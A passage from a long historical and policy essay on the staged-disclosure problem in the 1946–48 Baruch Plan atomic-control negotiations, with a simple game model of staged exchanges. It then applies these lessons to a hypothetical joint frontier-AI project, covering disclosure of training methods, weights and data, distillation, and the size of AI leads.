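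The majority objected mainly to the kind of control. Its third report, in May 1948, held that the proposals were not an adequate basis for an effective system. The Board had given the general reason two years earlier, when it concluded that inspectors could not make nationally owned plants safe. The majority also thought that periodic inspections left too much time to divert material between visits, and that the Soviet Union had largely ignored secret plants. The June text allowed special inspections, but it gave inspectors a right of access only to enterprises that mined, produced or stored atomic materials or used atomic energy. A government could have refused entry to a suspicious building by saying it was none of these, and the inspectors would have had to take the dispute to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

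### The offers of 1948

On 25 September 1948 the Soviet delegation asked the General Assembly to recommend a ban on atomic weapons, a control body under the Security Council, and a one-third cut within a year in the land, naval and air forces of the five permanent members. The proposal set no date for the ban. Equal percentage cuts would have left the Soviet army as large as before relative to its rivals, while the ban would have deprived the United States of the weapon it was counting on to offset that army.

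Later in the same session the Soviet Union made its largest concession on the order of the stages when it stopped insisting that a ban on the bomb come first. It offered to sign two conventions, one banning the bomb and one establishing control, at the same time and to bring them into force together.

The majority replied that this would make disarmament and control simultaneous only in law. A government can destroy a small stock of bombs in weeks, but a control body has to recruit inspectors, survey mines and learn how plants work before it can verify that any country is complying. If both conventions took effect on the same day, the United States would still have disarmed years before control was reliable. The Soviet Union had also not improved its proposal for control, so the second convention would have set up the inspectorate the majority had already judged inadequate.

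Both objections were reasonable, though only the second required a different kind of control. The two sides could in principle have dealt with the first by tying the destruction of bombs to progress in inspection, but that would have reintroduced stages, which the Soviet Union was not ready to accept in 1948. According to the Wilson Center, a directive drafted for the Soviet delegation that November rejected even a quota system for atomic production as useless unless governments first banned the bomb. The Soviet Union accepted proceeding in stages only in September 1954, five years after its first atomic test.

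### Destruction or disposal

In 1947 the negotiators argued over whether a treaty should provide for the "destruction" or the "disposal" of existing bombs. The Soviet Union wanted "destruction", the word in its draft convention, while the Americans preferred "disposal", which Baruch had used in his speech. The choice affected who would hold the most valuable part of the bomb.

The nuclear fuel at the centre of a bomb, plutonium or uranium-235, takes far longer to make than the explosives, wiring and casing around it. Workers who break up a bomb still have the fuel and can put it into another. To get rid of it, they would have to use it up in a reactor or, with uranium-235, dilute it with ordinary uranium, which would waste most of the work of separating it. The fuel could also run power stations, which gave everyone a reason to keep it.

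The speaker in the 1949 United Nations record said that the majority plan would remove the fuel from the American weapons. He argued that if nations kept dangerous materials, no inspection system could be stronger than their good faith, so the fuel had to go to an international agency. "Disposal" described this more accurately than "destruction", since the fuel would still exist.

The Soviet draft convention of 1946 would have been less strict in practice than its wording suggested. Three months after it took effect, there would have been no Authority to receive the fuel, so the fuel would have stayed in American storerooms. The draft required countries to destroy "incomplete" weapons but did not define them, and it is unclear whether a piece of plutonium counted as one. The United States could have obeyed the convention and still kept the plants, fuel and people it needed to rebuild its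 arsenal within months. The inspectors that the Soviet Union proposed in 1947 would have weighed the material and left it with its owner.

Yet the Soviet Union had good reason to distrust "disposal", which can also mean handing a finished bomb to someone else. In August 1946 Baruch's own advisers had discussed holding bombs in trust for the Security Council or giving them to a United Nations force. The Soviet delegates presumably did not know about these discussions, but Baruch's public wording did not rule out the idea. A treaty could have satisfied both sides on this point by requiring that every weapon be destroyed and its fuel transferred, with a date for each step.

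Checking American compliance with a ban would have been easier then than at any later time. A retrospective published by the International Atomic Energy Agency argues that the American stock was still so small that the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs. This supports the Soviet view that a ban on existing weapons was practical, but it does not address the risk that another country might later make bombs in secret.

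### How little the Soviet Union said about staged information

The Soviet Union objected far more to the late surrender of bombs than to the gradual release of information. In his speech of 14 February 1947, Gromyko discussed the ban on atomic weapons, their continuing production, the Authority's powers and the veto, but he did not complain that the United States was releasing its knowledge too slowly.

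Gromyko made the clearest challenge to staged disclosure on 19 June 1946, in a second proposal presented alongside his draft convention. He wanted the commission to set up two committees, according to a cable the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening. One would prepare agreements against the military use of atomic energy, including methods of policing production and a system of sanctions. The other would consider the exchange of scientific information, including technological processes, methods of industrial production, and the forms, sources and locations of raw materials.

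Gromyko's proposal would have overturned the American order of disclosure. It put industrial methods on the agenda before any control existed, whereas the Acheson committee wanted to withhold them until the Authority was ready to run plants. The Agreed Declaration had already ruled out sharing them until there were safeguards, and from August 1946 American law prohibited it in any case. The commission chose a different set of committees from the one Gromyko proposed.

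The full exchange of information on raw materials that Gromyko was asking for would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its own mines, as would the ore survey in the American plan. A narrower exchange might have won some support. On the same day, the Canadian delegate spoke of the value of specific proposals for exchanging basic scientific information and for cooperation between scientists.

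After that the subject nearly disappeared from the Soviet case. That October, the Soviet scientist on the technical committee described its conclusions as hypothetical because its information was limited and incomplete. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a broad international exchange of information, but made it a task of the International Control Commission, which governments would first have had to create by treaty. The Soviet position on when to share information had thus moved towards the American one.

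Several things could explain Soviet silence about the American timetable for releasing information. Soviet scientists already had a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs, and complaining about secrecy would have invited questions about Soviet secrecy. The bomb was also a better subject for public speeches than reactor data. The silence does not show that the Soviet Union would have accepted the timetable. Most of the information would have gone to an Authority that Gromyko rejected altogether, so he had little reason to argue about how quickly the Authority should receive it.

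## Whether another schedule could have been accepted

The sharpest American criticism of the stages came from inside Truman's cabinet. On 23 July 1946, less than six weeks after Baruch's speech, Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former Vice President, sent the President a long private letter about policy towards the Soviet Union. Wallace (1946) argued in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* that the atomic talks were heading for deadlock and that the United States should be ready to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" to establish international control.

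### The quarrel between Wallace and Baruch

Wallace accepted that control would have to come in steps, but he thought the American steps were too open-ended because the Soviet Union had no objective standard to meet and the United States had set no date for sharing its knowledge. The Soviet Union would have to wait until Washington declared itself satisfied. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. He thought Americans in the same position would also have offered a counterproposal for the record and put their real effort into building a bomb.

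Wallace told Truman that other governments would judge the United States by its actions, including the bomb tests at Bikini that month, continued production of bombs, $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments, and an effort to secure air bases across half the globe. Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a September press report, adds that he wanted to seek an agreement even if the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. He assumed that the United States had far more bargaining power than any other nation.

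The letter stayed private for eight weeks. Then, according to The Charlotte News (1946), the columnist Drew Pearson obtained a copy and Wallace's department released the text. Wallace had already angered Byrnes with a speech opposing a hard line towards Moscow, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September.

Baruch first tried to settle the matter in private. In *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946), he complained that Wallace's statements on the bomb were "not based on fact" and said Wallace should admit he had been misinformed. The two men met on 27 September. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*, Baruch told a press conference on 2 October that Wallace had conceded his errors at the meeting and then refused to sign a statement that his own representative had helped write. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance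 had created the impasse in the UN commission. Truman dismissed the dispute as largely personal.

Accounts differ on how much Wallace conceded. The Charlotte News (1946) reported that he accepted one correction, acknowledging that Baruch had a specific plan for sharing the secret, but still criticised American stockpiling and the attack on the veto. According to the editors' notes to the telephone message, he did not believe he had misinterpreted any facts. He probably conceded the point about the plan but refused the broader retraction Baruch wanted.

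Baruch was right about that narrow point, because he said in his speech that the charter would either fix the stages or set out a way of moving between them. The plan therefore did not formally let the United States hold back its knowledge for as long as it liked. Wallace's comparison to a card game also left out the first disclosure, which the United States would make during the negotiations, before the Soviet Union had revealed anything.

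Wallace was right that the plan lacked dates and standards. Baruch's condition for ending bomb production was a control system in "effective operation", but the plan didn't specify how to judge that, and neither his delegation nor the UN commission settled on a schedule that year. Atomic Archive's history of the Manhattan Project describes the American reductions as following "carefully defined stages", but although the Americans had described the order of the stages, nobody had defined when any of them would end.

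Wallace and Baruch were each partly right about American discretion. Wallace had misread Baruch's speech, but the United States still held most of the control he was complaining about. Hancock had told the delegation in August that the United States could not expect to judge the stages alone, but he said so in private, a month after Wallace's letter, and Eberstadt liked an alternative that would have given Washington a veto. The Acheson committee had publicly left the decision to stop making bombs to the American government, and nine days after Wallace wrote, the Atomic Energy Act left the release of industrial information to Congress.

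They also disagreed about the veto, although the facts there were not in dispute. Wallace thought the question irrelevant and wished Baruch had never raised it. The Charlotte News replied in an editorial that the offer was fair because the United States would also give up its veto. The columnist Walter Lippmann had made a stronger case for Wallace's side in June. He argued that no treaty could settle in advance what to do about a great power that broke it, because the only remedy would be war, which a veto could not prevent.

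### Why each side has to prefer going on

Wallace wanted the United States to commit to disclosing its information and destroying its bombs at specified times, or in return for specified actions by other countries. Looking at staged exchanges more generally is useful for judging whether this would have helped.

Two governments that cannot force each other to keep an agreement will complete a staged exchange only if, at every step, both prefer continuing to stopping. If the exchange stops, each keeps what it has received, including information such as reactor theory or a survey of the Urals. A promise to destroy bombs is less secure, because the government that made it can change its mind before the date arrives or build new bombs afterwards.

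A small example with illustrative numbers shows how the design of a schedule affects these choices. Suppose each side's concessions reduce its own security by 10 units in total and increase the other side's by 15, so that a completed exchange leaves both 5 units better off. Suppose also that each side gains 2 more units from a working control system at the end, mainly through confidence that nobody is secretly making bombs, and forfeits this benefit if it breaks the bargain.

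If the two sides exchange everything at once, a side that cheats saves 10 and loses only 2. Each expects the other to cheat, so neither agrees to the exchange.

Now suppose that the concessions are divided into ten equal steps, that both sides take each step simultaneously, and that each side stops as soon as the other does. Cheating at any step saves 1 unit but forfeits the final benefit of 2. Cheating before the last step also forfeits a gain of half a unit for each step still to come. Both sides therefore continue to the end. Without the final benefit, neither side would make the tenth concession, so neither would have a reason to make the ninth, and so on back to the first.

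The American concessions were hard to divide into equal steps. Suppose the United States gives up 1 unit of value in each of five concessions, which cover its theory, know-how and plants, and then 5 units in a final one, which covers its bombs and the right to make more. Suppose also that the Soviet Union makes all ten of its concessions before that final step. The United States can then keep 5 units by stopping and will lose only 2, so it stops. The Soviet Union has given up 10 units and received concessions worth 7.5, which leaves it 2.5 units worse off than if it had never signed. A Soviet government that foresaw this would refuse to sign.

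| Schedule | Most that a side can save by cheating at one step | Final benefit needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 10 | More than 10 |
| Ten equal steps | 1 | More than 1 |
| Five small American steps, then the bombs | 5 | More than 5 |

Gromyko's order has the same flaw with the sides reversed. If the United States gave up its bombs first and the Soviet Union then refused to let inspectors in, the United States would be 5 units worse off.

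### What dates and a neutral judge would change

Fixed dates make it obvious when a government has stopped. Under a condition such as "effective operation", a government can stop without admitting it by arguing that others have not yet done enough. Suppose it loses only half a unit of the final benefit in such a dispute, because outsiders cannot tell who is at fault. It then does better by stalling at the last of the ten equal steps, which saves it 1 unit, and the schedule collapses backwards as before. If it missed a fixed date, the breach would be open and it would lose the full 2 units. This supports Wallace's complaint about dates.

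Fixed dates might also have obliged the United States to make a concession on the agreed day even if the ore survey had failed and it got nothing in return. A neutral judge could prevent this by checking each stage before the next began, but the judge would sometimes be wrong. If the judge wrongly passed one stage in ten, the United States would lose 0.1 on average at a small step and 0.5 at the final one. These averages don't fully capture the American worry, because one mistake at the final step could leave the United States without bombs while a rival had some.

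If both governments make concessions at the same time, neither gets far ahead. If they take turns, the one that goes first always has to wait for the other to reciprocate, but this matters little when each concession is small.

The American negotiators could have made the last step smaller by halting production early and then giving up the bombs in batches. But the United States had few bombs in 1946, so it could have divided them into only a few batches. The last few bombs also mattered more than the rest, because giving them up would leave the country with none.

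The Soviet Union also had one large concession to make, giving up control of its mines. The American plan put that concession near the beginning and the largest American one at the end. A better schedule would have paired the two. But a schedule can only protect an exchange that both sides want. In the example, completing the exchange is worth 7 to each side. If Stalin valued a bomb of his own at 8, he would have refused any schedule.

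### How much Stalin wanted a bomb

Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center. That was before Truman had proposed any talks and ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the staged disclosure in the American plan cannot have caused it. Stalin's decision shows that he did not intend to rely on American promises, but it does not show that he would have refused to stop for a good enough offer. The United States also kept making bombs while it offered to give them up.

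An early American offer might have tested this. In September 1945 Stimson warned in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that unless the United States invited the Soviet Union into a partnership, Moscow would almost certainly begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", and might already have done so. He suggested approaching Moscow directly and offering to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. Washington chose to work through the United Nations instead and never made the offer.

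In their private cables from late 1946, Molotov and Stalin mostly discussed wording and tactics, judging by the Wilson Center's summaries. Stalin approved Molotov's point on inspection bodies and told him to keep inspection of atomic energy separate from inspection of other arms, because the first would be permanent and the second temporary. In early December he advised Molotov against adding points to an American draft resolution, because he expected the additions to fail.

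These cables are consistent with a government that wanted to look reasonable while it built a bomb. So is Skobeltsyn's advice to drop the "passive defense", since Beria, one of the two men he was advising, ran the bomb project. Stalin's distinction between permanent and temporary control is harder to dismiss as propaganda because he drew it in a private message. But he would have given up little by accepting permanent inspection under a Security Council where he had a veto.

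Some forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build a Soviet bomb whatever the Americans offered, which suggests that no schedule could have worked. But he also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This leaves open the possibility that Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the American promise, which a better schedule might have made more credible. Gromyko had led the negotiations and knew the Soviet leadership well, but he was recalling another man's intentions after decades of nuclear rivalry.

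Smith, the American ambassador, could not think of anything that would change Stalin's mind. His April cable to the State Department (1946) had allowed that the Soviets might reluctantly compromise if it served their national interest. But he found it hard to see how it would, since the Soviet leaders knew that the American system of government would not let Washington exploit its temporary lead.

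American officials had few ways of checking these guesses. On 20 November 1946 Smith called at the Soviet foreign ministry to ask for a meeting with Stalin. Dekanozov (1946) reported to Stalin that Smith wanted to pass Stalin's view on the control of atomic energy to Truman, who attached great importance to the question. Dekanozov told Smith that Stalin was on holiday. The UN commission had by then been meeting for five months, and Baruch submitted the draft of its final recommendations within three weeks.

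The Soviet Union's later conduct also counts against Wallace's hopes. It accepted the principle of stages in 1954, when it had bombs and could face a long transition on more equal terms. Wallace had warned of roughly this when he said Moscow might stall until it had caught up.

### Oppenheimer's doubts about the plan

Oppenheimer, who helped design the plan, doubted that the Soviet Union could accept it. On 5 April 1946, a week after the report came out, he discussed it with Baruch's team at Baruch's home. According to Hancock's note of the conversation, published by the State Department, Oppenheimer thought the system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He still wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal and so find out whether the Soviet leaders were willing to cooperate.

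He objected to the plan's design, which a new timetable would not have changed. The Authority's staff would have worked inside the Soviet Union permanently, mining ore and running plants in an economy where the state owned everything else. They might also have seen Soviet forced labour camps. The Authority would have decided how many reactors the country could have, and the rule of strategic balance might have kept that number low, even though large parts of the Soviet Union were short of other sources of power. In the example's terms, the final benefit was smaller for Moscow than the Board had hoped.

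In June 1946, three days after Baruch's speech, a committee of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a less intrusive alternative, a draft treaty that left atomic plants in national hands. An international commission would have had full powers of inspection and would have allocated uranium to countries according to their peaceful needs. The draft kept the Security Council veto over punishment. If the commission suspected a country of a violation, every member would have suspended atomic trade with that country during the investigation.

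The Carnegie draft would have removed two of the main Soviet complaints. It would also have sent international inspectors into the Soviet Union, and the Board had already concluded that inspection of national plants could not work. The draft used essentially the same stages as the American plan, so it did not solve the problem of timing. Neither government took it up, so nobody can say whether Moscow would have treated it differently from the American plan.

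### Whether Washington wanted an agreement

American intentions were mixed as well. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the President, told Baruch that "the only practicable line of approach" was an agreement to outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war, except when a majority vote authorised it. Such an agreement would have let countries keep all their bombs. After Gromyko presented his counterproposal, the conservative columnist David Lawrence reported relief in Washington among people who had never wanted to share the secret and had feared that the Soviet Union might accept the American plan.

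Hancock did not share Oppenheimer's confidence that Americans would act quickly if another nation broke the rules. In his note, he recalled that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war and had done nothing. He was not sure that Americans would use atomic bombs against a country because it had seized a plant or opened a secret mine, and he called this the crux of the issue. If he was right, the year's warning that the Board relied on was less useful than it seemed, and American officials had more reason to keep their own bombs.

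Historians still debate whether the United States ever seriously expected the plan to pass, as the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* notes. The British physicist Patrick Blackett suspected that some Americans supported it because they knew it would fail. He was probably right about some people, but there is little sign that Baruch and his advisers were among them. They slowly accepted the Board's design and seem to have believed in it. Oppenheimer's advice also shows that an official could expect a refusal and still make the offer in good faith.

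Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, similarly conclude from the years 1944 to 1951 that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical.

### Who closed off the bargain

Historians who blame American policy for the failure point to both the terms and the way officials drew them up. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stresses Washington's mistaken belief that its atomic monopoly would last a long time. Wu criticises the negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. The Board had consulted scientists, industrial experts and geologists, but its report mentions no specialists on the Soviet Union.

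These criticisms are fair, and they explain why the American offer was worse than it needed to be, but they do not show that a better one would have succeeded. Herken's point also complicates the view that a bargain was available. American officials would have had more reason to offer generous terms if they had known that a Soviet bomb was three years away, but having a bomb that close would also have made Stalin less likely to accept them.

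Barton Bernstein blamed both governments in a 1974 article in the *Journal of American History*, concluding that neither was ready to take the risks the other required. His conclusion fits the example, in which each side's preferred order leaves the other exposed at the largest step.

Wallace's supporters could answer that a more trusting American government would have changed the Soviet calculation too. In History Is Now Magazine's *Was the Cold War Inevitable*, the historian Benn Steil argues that under a President Wallace there would have been no Truman Doctrine, Marshall Plan, NATO or policy of containment. Although most of these came after the atomic talks had stalled, his list suggests that a government willing to take Wallace's advice would have differed in many other ways, and a timetable for atomic disclosure could not have made up for all of them.

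### The schedule with the best chance

The most promising schedule would probably have paired control of Soviet mines with an early American concession on bombs, both on fixed dates. Lippmann noticed in June 1946 that the Soviet proposal was better for the United States militarily than most Americans thought. If the United States destroyed its bombs but kept Hanford, Oak Ridge and its trained people, it could make more, but it could never take back what it told other countries about reactors. In this sense the American plan made its concessions in the wrong order, since it released knowledge first and gave up replaceable weapons last.

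Suppose the two governments had agreed that the United States would stop producing bombs on the day international geologists entered the Soviet mines, and would then destroy its bombs in batches as the survey advanced. It would have handed over its plants only at the end, so it could still have rebuilt its stock within months if the survey had failed. This schedule would have met Gromyko's complaint about continued production and Wallace's about dates.

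American officials would have objected to those months. They were counting on bombs that were ready to use against a much larger Soviet army, and Truman had refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure nobody else could make one. Congress would also have had to agree.

Stalin would have had a stronger objection. Control of the mines would have ended his programme while the Americans kept their plants, and even after the plants had gone, the Americans would have kept their experience. Groves estimated that this experience alone would let them make a bomb again in about two years. The Soviet Union, which had never run a plutonium plant, would have needed longer. A schedule could give Soviet engineers the American drawings and let them work alongside Americans in the Authority's plants, but only in its later stages, after Moscow had given up the chance to learn by building its own bomb.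 Stalin would probably have refused this schedule too. It would still have been a better offer than Baruch's, because the United States would have had to say when it would stop making bombs, which would have answered Moscow's complaint that the date was indefinite.

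## What an AI project could disclose in stages

In a joint AI project, several states would develop frontier AI together. The leading member would start with most of the knowledge, and the joint body would have to learn a good deal of it before it could build models or judge their dangers. The Board of Consultants would have recognised this problem. Such a project is hypothetical, but AI companies already decide what to publish and what to hold back, and outsiders measure how quickly rivals catch up. We can therefore estimate roughly how much of its lead the leading member would lose through each kind of disclosure.

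Most of the knowledge concerns training. A developer first trains a model to predict text ("pretraining") and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it particular skills. Both stages run on large numbers of specialised chips, and developers measure the computing work, or compute, by counting arithmetic operations. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

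### Six classes of AI knowledge

Nobody has measured how much a leading developer would lose by releasing each class of its knowledge, so the losses in this table are rough judgements.

| Class | What the joint body would need it for | Likely cost in lead time | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and incident reports | Judging how dangerous a model is and what has gone wrong | Small for the results, larger for the evidence behind them | No, but each new model makes them less relevant |
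| Safety methods: ways to train, monitor and restrain models | Making its own models safe and checking its members' models | Small, unless the method also makes models more capable | No |
| Training methods and algorithmic insights, including the choice of data | Building models of its own | Up to several months | No |
| Engineering know-how, such as keeping thousands of chips working together | Carrying out large training runs | Months, but it passes slowly | No, though the holder can withdraw its engineers |
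| Model weights | Running, testing and modifying the model | Possibly the whole lead in that model | No, once someone has a copy |
| Security arrangements | Judging whether weights are safe with each member | None directly, but possibly the whole lead if a thief uses them | Partly, by changing them |

Security arrangements are the exception in the last column because their owner can replace them after they are disclosed. Replacing them takes time, though, and attackers can now move quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a case from October 2026 in which an AI model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. An incident report that described a weakness in one member's defences would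 be similarly dangerous until every site with the same weakness had repaired it.

### Where safety and capability overlap

The Board thought it could give delegates theory without know-how. An AI developer may find this kind of separation harder, because evidence that a model is safe can also reveal how the developer built it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty of staged disclosure. METR, which evaluates frontier AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing,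 although some were hard to describe without revealing them. A government that received such a report would learn the conclusions but would not see most of the evidence for them.

The overlap was probably unusually large because METR was studying how fast the company's own research was advancing. A test of whether a model obeys instructions to shut down would reveal much less about training.

Safety methods also overlap with capability because, as Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning teaches models to be honest and harmless as well as to solve science problems and write code. A company that explained in detail how it rewards honest answers would also reveal part of how it rewards correct ones. Rules for monitoring a finished model, or for limiting what it may do without permission, are easier to share separately.

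Some information shows how strong a developer is without showing how it got there. Pretraining loss, for instance, measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Laboratories rarely publish their loss figures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures and proposed that laboratories agree not to cross common limits, based partly on loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures less than two weeks later. The closest atomic equivalent was the size of the bomb stockpile, which Tolman's declassification committee had put in its last class. The two competing companies released their loss figures early because they wanted to discuss a common limit, which neither could do without showing where it stood.

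A joint body could also examine some evidence without receiving a copy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators from member states could do similar work for a joint project, and their governments would receive conclusions from people they trusted. But the evaluators would remember what they saw, and the better they understood the field, the more knowledge they could take home. Atomic inspectors would have posed the same problem.

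### What methods, data and know-how are worth

Ho and his co-authors provide a way to put a rough figure on training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then related a model's capability *C* to the number of operations *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

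Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. On their central estimate, improvements in *b* cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. A developer with fixed compute would gain about 0.3 units of capability a year from better methods, while the best models as a group were gaining 0.55 units a year from all causes.

Suppose a rival has the same hardware as the leader but methods that are a year old. If the leader discloses its current methods, the rival gains 0.3 units, which is worth between six and seven months of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for the yearly gain, so the disclosure could be worth anything from about two months to eleven. Their sixfold figure is just as uncertain, because it depends on data from only three families of models, and the individual estimates range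 from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Some of a leading developer's knowledge is in its data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run, so the proportions may differ at full scale. If they are similar, a developer could publish every algorithm it uses and still keep much of its advantage, because the joint body would also need the datasets or the methods for selecting them.

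The value of a method also depends on who receives it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A member state with few chips would gain little from learning of it, just as the Acheson committee expected early disclosures to do little for a country whose bomb programme would be slow anyway. The main danger would be that the state passed the method on to someone with more hardware.

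Engineering know-how is harder to value because the people who have it rarely write it all down. They gain it by running large experiments and finding out why those fail, so developers with more chips learn faster. A joint body would probably need engineers from the leading company for its first large training runs, much as Groves expected a foreign atomic plant to need American labour.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of plants and ore

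AI hardware is fairly similar to the physical facilities that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report distinguished from knowledge. Large data centres are hard to hide because they take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity. The United States also already restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

Hardware is also unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of *k* implies that a rival with all of the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute would be about eight months behind. The leader could therefore disclose its methods and keep an advantage, as the United States would have kept Hanford after explaining reactor theory.

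But chips become less of an obstacle as methods improve. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, about 5,400 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time a year later, and about 900 the year after that. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding 900 chips than 32,000. Atomic inspectors had no problem on this scale, because physics sets a lower limit on how much plutonium a bomb needs.

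This weakens one attractive order of disclosure, in which governments control hardware first and then publish the methods. The Board's plan put control of ore first for similar reasons. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal of this kind, Plan A, which would make algorithms public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use them. The writer fears that the figure of 10^26 operations means unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the released Claude models, but that the strongest may have used more compute. The concern still holds over time, because every improvement the project published would reduce the number of chips an evader needed.

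Model weights fit neither of the 1946 categories, because they take expensive machinery months to produce, as plutonium does, but can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A government that copied a model could also use it at once, without the year's work that would have followed the seizure of an atomic plant, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

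The Board's main reassurance was that the plants and bombs would still be on American soil if the plan collapsed halfway. A joint AI project could not offer the same reassurance once it had shared its model weights, because every member would keep a working copy if the project collapsed.

A member that received the weights would still lack part of the leader's advantage. Its engineers could run the model, alter it and train it further, but they could not tell from the weights how the developer produced it, and they would need the methods and data to build a successor on their own. The model would help them work these out, however, since Anthropic says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions.

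The holder could avoid handing over the weights by running the model on its own machines and letting members send it questions. If the project broke down, the holder could cut off access, and the members would keep only the answers they had already received.

### How distillation discloses what a model can do

Those answers can be valuable because a developer can train a weaker model on a strong model's replies to its questions, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model made by Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without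 going back to OpenAI.

Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model, but not everything a leading model does, and the smaller model still needs compute for its own training.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each account suits the side it comes from, and neither includes a measurement of distillation's effect alone. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese models.

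Even if distillation explains only a small part of the gap, it affects what a leading state can withhold. The United States could run Hanford without showing anybody how it worked, but an AI company earns money by letting customers use its model, and each answer reveals a little of what the model has learned. A state that withheld a model's weights from its partners would therefore protect less than it seemed to if the company still sold access to the public.

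### How long an AI lead lasts

The best evidence on the length of a lead comes from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Researchers work out how long ago closed models reached the scores that open-weight models reach now. Epoch AI has done this for general capability and for narrower skills, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done it for cyber capabilities.

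| Date of finding | Capability | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The companies with the best models are also close to one another in capability. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, or a little over four months at the rate the best models were improving.

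These figures may understate how long a rival would need to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which researchers can measure from test scores. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which depends on the follower's chips, staff and methods. The Acheson committee was estimating the forward-looking gap when it discussed a five-year programme. A country four months behind by the backward-looking measure might need a year to get there if it is short of chips. The remaining difference is also large for some tasks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than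 the strongest closed American models.

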